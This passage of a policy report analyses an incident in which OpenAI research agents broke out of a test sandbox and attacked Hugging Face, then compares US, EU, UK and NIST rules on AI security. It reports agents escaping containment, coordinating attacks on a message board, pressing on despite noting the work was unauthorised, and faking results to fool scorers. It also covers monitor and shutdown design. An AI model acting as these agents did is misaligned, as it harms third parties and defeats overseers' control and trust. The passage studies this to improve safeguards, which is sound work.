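Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of agents attacking the infrastructure might not have been enough. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and half would have attacked without the reduction, about 100 would still have attacked with it, and one success posted to a message board could have helped all the others. Auto-review would have reduced the danger further, but it sometimes asks the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it, and no user is monitoring each of thousands of automated test runs.

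OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and it ran them knowing what to look for. It also says that the monitors it had in place by late August, which check a model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem), would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had studied this incident to improve the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, although METR's researchers thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

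The claim that production safeguards would have flagged the attack is therefore well supported. Whether they would have prevented it depends partly on how people would have responded to the warnings, and the record from May and June is discouraging.

The safeguards were missing because OpenAI had chosen them according to who was using the model. By this reasoning, a product needs classifiers and close supervision because a customer may be malicious, while a researcher is a trusted employee who may need a model that doesn't refuse. This doesn't account for what the model itself might do with its tools, credentials and network connections, whoever is using it. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but it did not monitor these tests. Its 2024 design for research clusters dealt mainly with people who might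 steal the weights, whereas the SL5 draft treats the model as a possible insider threat.

A developer could instead ask which safeguards a test needs to turn off. Measuring hacking skill requires a model that will attempt to hack, but the test can run without shared credentials, a connected package service or unread logs. If Heron's developer switched off Heron's refusals for such a test, it would have good reason to isolate and monitor Heron more strictly than it does for any customer, because it would have removed one of the limits on Heron's behavior.

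### What OpenAI changed

By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It then slowed its work on new products. The largest changes, with the state that OpenAI last reported for each in these accounts, were:

| Measure | What OpenAI did | State by 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks | Pause over; work resumed in stages under new rules |
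| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back for longer | Restarted on 28 August |
| Smaller experimental runs | Held some of them back | Some still on hold |
| Isolation | Required virtual machines for high-risk code, with two independent layers of network limits, and removed the package service from the sandboxes | In use for some work, while OpenAI was still upgrading the rest in late August |
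| Monitoring | Required it for all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | In force, and extended to every use of Astra with tools |

OpenAI later sold Astra as GPT-6 Astra. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and further safety work had delayed its release by "a certain number of weeks". Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but the model that took over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July belonged to the same family. OpenAI was also cautious because it had found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

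The hold on the largest run ended two days after OpenAI published its technical report, so outsiders had little time beforehand to comment on whether the new rules were adequate.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches, so a company that spends $10 million running models in tests would pay about $2 million more to monitor them. The most serious alerts now go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff could see that something strange was happening and let it continue, but it still relies on someone being willing to interrupt expensive work. OpenAI says it is building a way to stop tests automatically if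 the people it alerts do not respond.

The shutdown was also incomplete. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint from that family still in use.

OpenAI has since built a decoy test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model can attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, although a model that recognised the decoy would also pass. Sol's result is concerning because the model was already on sale and its customers were relying on those safeguards.

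### Faulty containment or misaligned models

Some of the evidence points to an engineering failure. OpenAI gave skilled hacking agents a set of hacking tasks, some of them unintentionally impossible, in a sandbox with a weakness that let them get out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It had sent every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud in a mode that only simulates the result. On this reading, the models pursued a narrow goal too hard, and a better sandbox would have solved the problem.

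This explanation does not fully account for the training record. The agents that wrote the first notes in May were not taking a hacking test, and an agent asked to complete a spreadsheet made one of the earliest attempts to get around the network limits. OODA Loop's *What Happened* objects that these models were "without the excuse" of a cyber evaluation and that OpenAI then trained them on the results. OpenAI's review partly supports this objection. It found that serious cheating and unauthorised communication increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that some of the cheating earned rewards, which encouraged more of it.

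This is evidence of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and the agents' written reasoning is further evidence. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A second stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

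Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their work. METR found that at least 20% expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts and that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. All the faked results it found were small tests, and the stated aim was always to deceive the automated scorer rather than a person. Still, the lesson about logs from the ByteDance case applies to models as well as to staff. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two use different definitions.

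METR's inquiry had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Its three researchers spent six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that Sol may have described the other agents too charitably, in which case those agents behaved worse than METR reported.

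OpenAI accepts both explanations but calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. Even if the combination was rare, the tendencies also appeared outside this incident. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had reported that a long-running model used inside the company failed in new ways that the company's usual tests had missed. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

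Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which containment failed in a simpler way than in OpenAI's. The tests were connected to the internet by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. The models had also been told they were in a simulation, which gave them some reason to think their targets were not real. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. OpenAI's agents look worse by comparison, since they had to defeat several controls and some recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task.

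Other developers had similar problems. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) reports that a Meta model hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its test. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The institute's finding casts some doubt on that claim.

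Better containment would have protected Hugging Face even from misaligned models, and engineers can test a network boundary more directly than they can test a model's intentions. With tens of thousands of agents running, depending on every one of them to refuse would also be unwise. But containment can do less for a product, because customers buy agents to read their mail, use their accounts and work on the internet. A model that looks for a way around every obstacle would still do so when it has that access.

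## How laws and official guidance divide the two duties

Most existing rules treat protecting a model and assuring its behaviour as separate duties, and the US defence act for fiscal 2026 nearly gives each its own section. But a product safety law would hardly have applied to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell it, and a law about guarding weights would not have applied either, because the agents are not known to have taken any.

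### Three sections of the defence act

Congress sets policy for the US armed forces each year in a National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections deal with AI security, and each assigns the work to a different group.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the secretary of defence 180 days to adopt a cybersecurity policy for the AI that the Department of Defense uses. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, leaked data, tampering and attempts to extract a model. It must also cover "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that the code runs when a user loads the model. The department must also review its own practices, including the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation.

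*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to the AI that the department buys. It requires the secretary to develop a framework for cybersecurity and physical security, and then to change the purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. The section covers weights, source code, training data and the details of the methods used to develop a system. A contractor's training cluster could therefore come under a Pentagon purchasing rule even if soldiers use the model only through a chat window. For the most capable systems, the strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal term for computers that handle things like intelligence and military command. This is roughly the protection that RAND's upper levels are meant to provide, though the act does not use RAND's scale.

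Congress also took a partial position on two disputes about training clusters. The secretary must weigh the benefits of each security requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Any extra requirements for the most capable systems should, where feasible, suit all of the department's software, although they may include parts written specially for AI. People could accept that wording whether or not they think a training cluster is an ordinary cloud with expensive chips.

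*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending advanced AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The agency must identify which parts of the supply chain and the development process would help such a state most if its spies got into them. Companies may help write the guidance, but the section does not require them to follow it.

| Section | Who must act | What it covers | When it was due | Public by early December 2026 |
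|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | The department | AI the department uses | Policy by 16 June 2026; report to Congress by 31 August | Apparently no policy |
| 1513 | The department, then its contractors | AI the department buys, with its weights, methods and data | Status update by 16 June 2026; no deadline for the framework | Apparently no framework |
| 6601 | The NSA | Advanced AI that hostile states may steal or sabotage | No deadline | Apparently no guidance under this section |

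The three sections in the table differ more clearly in who has to do the work than in whether they protect training or deployed systems. The policy under section 1512 has to include security measures throughout a system's life, and section 1513 applies to companies that only store or host a model.

Even the Congressional Research Service seems to have conflated the two duties. Its *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning among the risks that the section 1512 policy must address, but the enacted text puts both in section 1513.

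The same overview describes Section 1533, which treats the two duties together. The section sets up a team to write one framework for assessing the department's AI models, with standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. Section 1534 creates a task force to build sandboxes for AI experiments and set standard requirements for them. Those requirements look more important after July 2026 than they probably did when Congress passed the act.

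### What the US government has delivered

Implementation of Section 1513 was always likely to be slow. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* that Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the contractors' requirements. Congress also told the secretary to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme that checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. That programme began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to finalise.

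The programme's second phase, which was to add more checks by outside assessors, was due to start on 10 November 2026. The department suspended it while a task force reviews the programme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). Contractors still assess themselves under the first phase. In late October the task force set out short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

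If the AI framework took as long to reach its second phase as CMMC was scheduled to, contractors would face it in late 2032. It could well go faster, because the department would be extending an existing program. But CMMC rests largely on NIST's controls for contractors, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that these controls, among other standards, were not designed for training clusters. A framework that only extended them would have the same gaps.

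It is harder to tell whether anything has come of section 6601, because the NSA may publish its guidance in classified form and share it with whichever companies it chooses. Most of the agency's public guidance is for people who use AI. Its April 2024 guidance was for organisations that deploy systems built by others, and in April 2026 it joined the Australian Signals Directorate and others in publishing advice on adopting AI agents carefully. Its March 2026 guidance is closer to the subject of section 6601 because it covers risks from training data, models, hardware and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

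The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) defines AI security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability "from design through deployment". It defines reliability separately, as the ability to perform as required without failure under given conditions. Its definition of incident response, however, covers both attacks and technical malfunctions. This is sensible because the people who first notice a fault seldom know which of the two caused it, and ByteDance's engineers took months to find out.

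The memorandum gave agencies until early October to set up partnerships with willing companies to help protect the most advanced AI. The help could include threat intelligence, joint research and assistance with vetting staff, which would partly answer one of the main open questions in the SL5 draft. Agencies had the same deadline for standard testing methods and a joint strategy that sets baseline security practices.

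One of its demands brings the two duties into conflict. The White House wants to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers would want that assurance, but a supplier that needs approval first may leave a known flaw open for longer. Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer because it controlled the servers. The obvious way to meet the demand is to run the model on the government's own networks. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May to deploy their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks. Each installation that holds weights is another copy to guard, though a classified network is presumably safer than most places to keep one.

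Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude, was not among the eight. As a purchasing rule, section 1513 binds only companies that sell to the Pentagon, so it is a weak way to protect the weights of a leading developer that the Pentagon refuses to deal with.

Two bills in the Senate would add reporting duties. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. As Vincent describes it, they would have to tell the department who has access to their weights and training, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would also have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it and serious vulnerabilities within seven days.

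An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), covers both duties. Its list of reportable incidents includes stolen weights, poisoned training data, altered checkpoints, and models that act without authorisation or try to copy out their own weights. It would also require a senior official to approve high-consequence uses, such as support for lethal targeting, before the military relied on them. The official would need to see what amounts to a short assurance case: realistic tests, known limitations, procedures for switching the system off, and a plan for monitoring it afterwards. Tests in a controlled environment would not need approval, which is reasonable if the environment is actually controlled.

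Neither bill had become law when its text or the reporting on it was published. The deadlines would also depend on someone noticing the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role within about two days of the alert on 19 July, inside 72 hours, but OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet in May.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to civilian AI and excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it covers almost exactly what the US defence act leaves out. It also splits the duties differently, giving one set to providers of high-risk systems and another to providers of the most capable models.

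Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which are AI used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or in the safety parts of certain products. Providers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults that involve no attacker. The security requirements cover data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. The article therefore covers training as well as the deployed system. This is awkward for a company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model, because it is responsible for measures against poisoning in training data it has never seen.

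Article 15 would probably not apply to Heron as the insurer currently uses it. The act's list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance, and a claims assistant does neither. If the insurer began using Heron to price health policies, Article 15 would probably apply.

No one has to comply with Article 15 yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but it also means that people affected by the systems will wait longer for the assurance.

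Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess the risks and report serious incidents. They must also give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so in Europe the rule protecting the weights of the largest models took effect well before the rule about high-risk systems built on them.

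"Adequate" is open to wide interpretation. The act's preamble mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, but it does not specify which attackers these measures should stop. A data centre that could keep out criminals but not a foreign intelligence service might pass or fail depending on who assessed it. It is also unclear how far Article 55 covers the training environment, since the act generally excludes research and development on a model before it goes on the market.

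### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies at a stage closer to training. Since January 2026, large developers of frontier models have had to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement covers sabotage as well as theft, and the framework must also address risks from models the company uses only internally.

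"Unreleased" could describe a model the public cannot use yet or weights the developer has not published. Heron's customers use the model every day but have never had the weights. The second reading seems more natural, and under it the duty would continue after launch and cover the servers that process the insurer's questions.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own level of protection. A developer could publish a framework that promised to stop only amateurs, and the main penalty would be embarrassment. However, it can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but this rule has a large gap because stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy copied Heron's weights and nobody was hurt as a result, Heron's developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident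 under this law.

Illinois has gone further towards assurance. A law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit's value will depend on what the auditors can see. Anthropic objected to RAND's assessment of its security because RAND had no access to its internal systems. An auditor with that access could check who can open the weight storage and whether the monitoring works, but would learn little more than an outsider could from the published framework alone.

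### Who must act in Britain

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and it is more careful than any of these laws about who should do what. It divides the people around an AI system into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators put one to work in their own infrastructure or do so for clients. Data custodians control the data a system needs, end-users use the system, and affected entities are people and technologies outside it. (The code's definition has affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI, which looks like a slip.)

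One organisation can belong to several groups. Heron's insurer is a system operator, and also a data custodian because it controls the claims files. It would become a developer too if it trained Heron further to fit its own policies.

The code has 13 principles and names the groups mainly responsible for all but one. It lists both developers and system operators for 11 principles, and developers alone for documenting data, models and prompts. Data custodians are listed for three. The principle on communicating with end-users names no group, but most of its provisions are addressed to system operators. These labels alone barely divide the work between developers and system operators.

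Most of the division between developers and system operators is in the detailed provisions. Developers must keep separate environments for development and tuning, with technical access controls, and must protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk. They must record where and when they obtained public training data, because poisoning is usually discovered after training, if at all. They must also release fingerprints of the components they supply so that recipients can check those components. System operators must test a system before they deploy it, with the developer's support, and must log what the system and its users do. They should also be able to restore a known good state.

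One provision handles the boundary between the two groups better than the statutes do. It requires a developer that finds a threat it cannot fix to tell system operators, who have to include it in their own threat models and tell end-users. For example, Heron's developer cannot rule out prompt injection, in which Heron obeys a hidden instruction. The insurer has to learn this early enough to limit the assistant's permissions, and claims handlers have to know why Heron can't open certain files.

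The code is not meant for academics who build AI only for research and will never deploy it. This exemption rests on the assumption that an undeployed system can't harm anyone outside the lab. That holds for a model that only classifies images on a laptop, but it is less reliable for an agent with a network connection.

The UK government wrote the code as the basis for an international standard, ETSI TS 104 223. The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how to meet each provision and allows other solutions. Customers who want a firmer commitment from a supplier could write the code's voluntary provisions into their contract, which would make them binding between the two parties.

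### NIST's five overlays

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists five planned overlays, one for each use case. The first four cover generative AI such as assistants, predictive AI such as credit scoring, single agents, and groups of agents working together. The fifth is for developers and would match NIST's general catalogue of controls to two other NIST documents, one on developing AI software securely and the other a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models.

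The insurer would need the first of these overlays and, once Heron could take actions, the third. Heron's developer would need the fifth, and might also need the agent overlays, because developers run agents on their own clusters, as OpenAI did in July. A developer that read only the fifth could miss the overlay most relevant to that incident.

NIST published a concept paper on its overlays in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the one for predictive AI in January 2026. The project's page lists no draft for developers, so operators of training clusters still have no official overlay to apply. Predictive AI is a sensible place to begin because banks and employers already use it widely and its behaviour is easier to measure, though it is the use case furthest from a frontier training run.

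The project took its present name, abbreviated COSIS, on 20 October 2026, three weeks after the executive order that required the change. NIST's earlier documents keep the old name, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), so anyone searching for the overlays needs both names.

### The argument for one continuous task

Some security specialists prefer not to divide the work. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a RAND publication by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), treats security as a single effort throughout a system's life. Its *Securing the AI Lifecycle* part has four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. It sorts controls into 15 families, such as supply chain security and incident response, and marks the phases in which each family appears. Eleven families appear in all four phases.

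RAND deliberately repeats families such as access control across the phases, because each family has to take a different form in each phase and a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system. The weights support this argument, since the same file passes from the training cluster to the public servers.

The 11 include both access control and testing. The table gives examples of each from the guide, except for testing in the deploy phase. That entry is an example for Heron, because the guide's main list for that phase covers only protecting weights.

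| Phase | Access control | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff see sensitive data only as far as their work requires | Mock break-ins against access controls |
| Develop | Roles limit who can enter training environments and stores of models | Simulated attacks on the model; checks that nobody has altered the test data |
| Deploy | Only authorised staff can reach the encrypted weights, which stay on servers | An attempt to copy Heron's weights from a serving machine |
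| Operate | Only authorised users can reach the model; passwords and keys are protected | Regular security assessments of the model in use |

The rule behind the second column hardly changes from phase to phase. Each person or program gets the least access that will do the job, and somebody records that access and withdraws it when the job is over. A developer could run this through one identity system, and building four would be foolish. One stolen staff login might also work in several phases, which is a good reason for one team to watch them all.

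A few dozen people may be able to open the weight storage, while Heron's public service may have millions of users. Any of those users could log in properly and still be distilling the model, so protecting the service successfully requires more than checking logins.

Securing a model in operation also means controlling the model's own access. EchoLeak relied on Copilot's access to files, and the attacker never had to log in. In the longer list of controls in the guide's appendix, RAND suggests that restricting a model's interface to authorised users helps against "excessive agency", meaning a system that can do more than it should. RAND may be thinking of strangers giving orders to an agent directly. The restriction seems unlikely to help when an authorised claims handler asks Heron to summarise a stranger's email.

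In every phase, testing means that people try to break something for a limited time. But a repaired flaw in a login page tends to stay repaired, while the next version of a model may be less resistant to attacks. Who can do the testing also depends on the phase. Heron's developer can't test whether the model leaks the insurer's files, because only the insurer can connect the model to them.

Testing can also create a risk, mostly in the develop phase, because developers sometimes have to switch off a model's safeguards to attack it properly. RAND recommends such attacks before release to find weaknesses. In the operate phase, an insurer would normally test the assistant with safeguards on, because its staff use that version.

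The 11 ticks out of 15 prove less than they seem to, because names like "access control" and "logging" are so broad that they would also apply to every phase of running a hospital. A tick means only that some control of that kind belongs in that phase. Comparing the controls themselves is more useful, and the differences can be sharp. For example, RAND recommends network segmentation, which is part of one of the 11 families, for training environments in the cloud. It works well around such an environment, but much less well among the chips inside a large cluster.

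The guide also overstates how well some controls work against the threats it links them to. RAND lists training staff to recognise social engineering (tricking people) as a measure against prompt injection. This might help if an employee was about to paste a suspicious document into a chat. It would not have helped the victims of an attack like EchoLeak, which did not require them to open the email. RAND also recommends watching for anomalies in training loss, a measure of the model's errors, to detect poisoning. That could catch a crude attack, but the poisoned share of the data in the 250-document experiment was probably too small to noticeably change the average loss.

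In the table, runtime monitoring, which watches a system for odd behaviour while it runs, starts only in the deploy phase. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running during evaluation, in what RAND would call the develop phase, and OpenAI was not monitoring those tests. The guide's detailed list for evaluation does include continuous security monitoring of systems and networks, but a developer that worked from the overview alone could repeat OpenAI's mistake. The idea of one continuous task is right in this case, but the table doesn't extend it to runtime monitoring in the develop phase.

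The same is true of decommissioning, which has ticks only under "design" and "operate". The UK code does ask both developers and system operators to securely delete data and configuration details when they retire a model. OpenAI had to retire a whole family of research models it had never deployed, and its staff at first missed a checkpoint.
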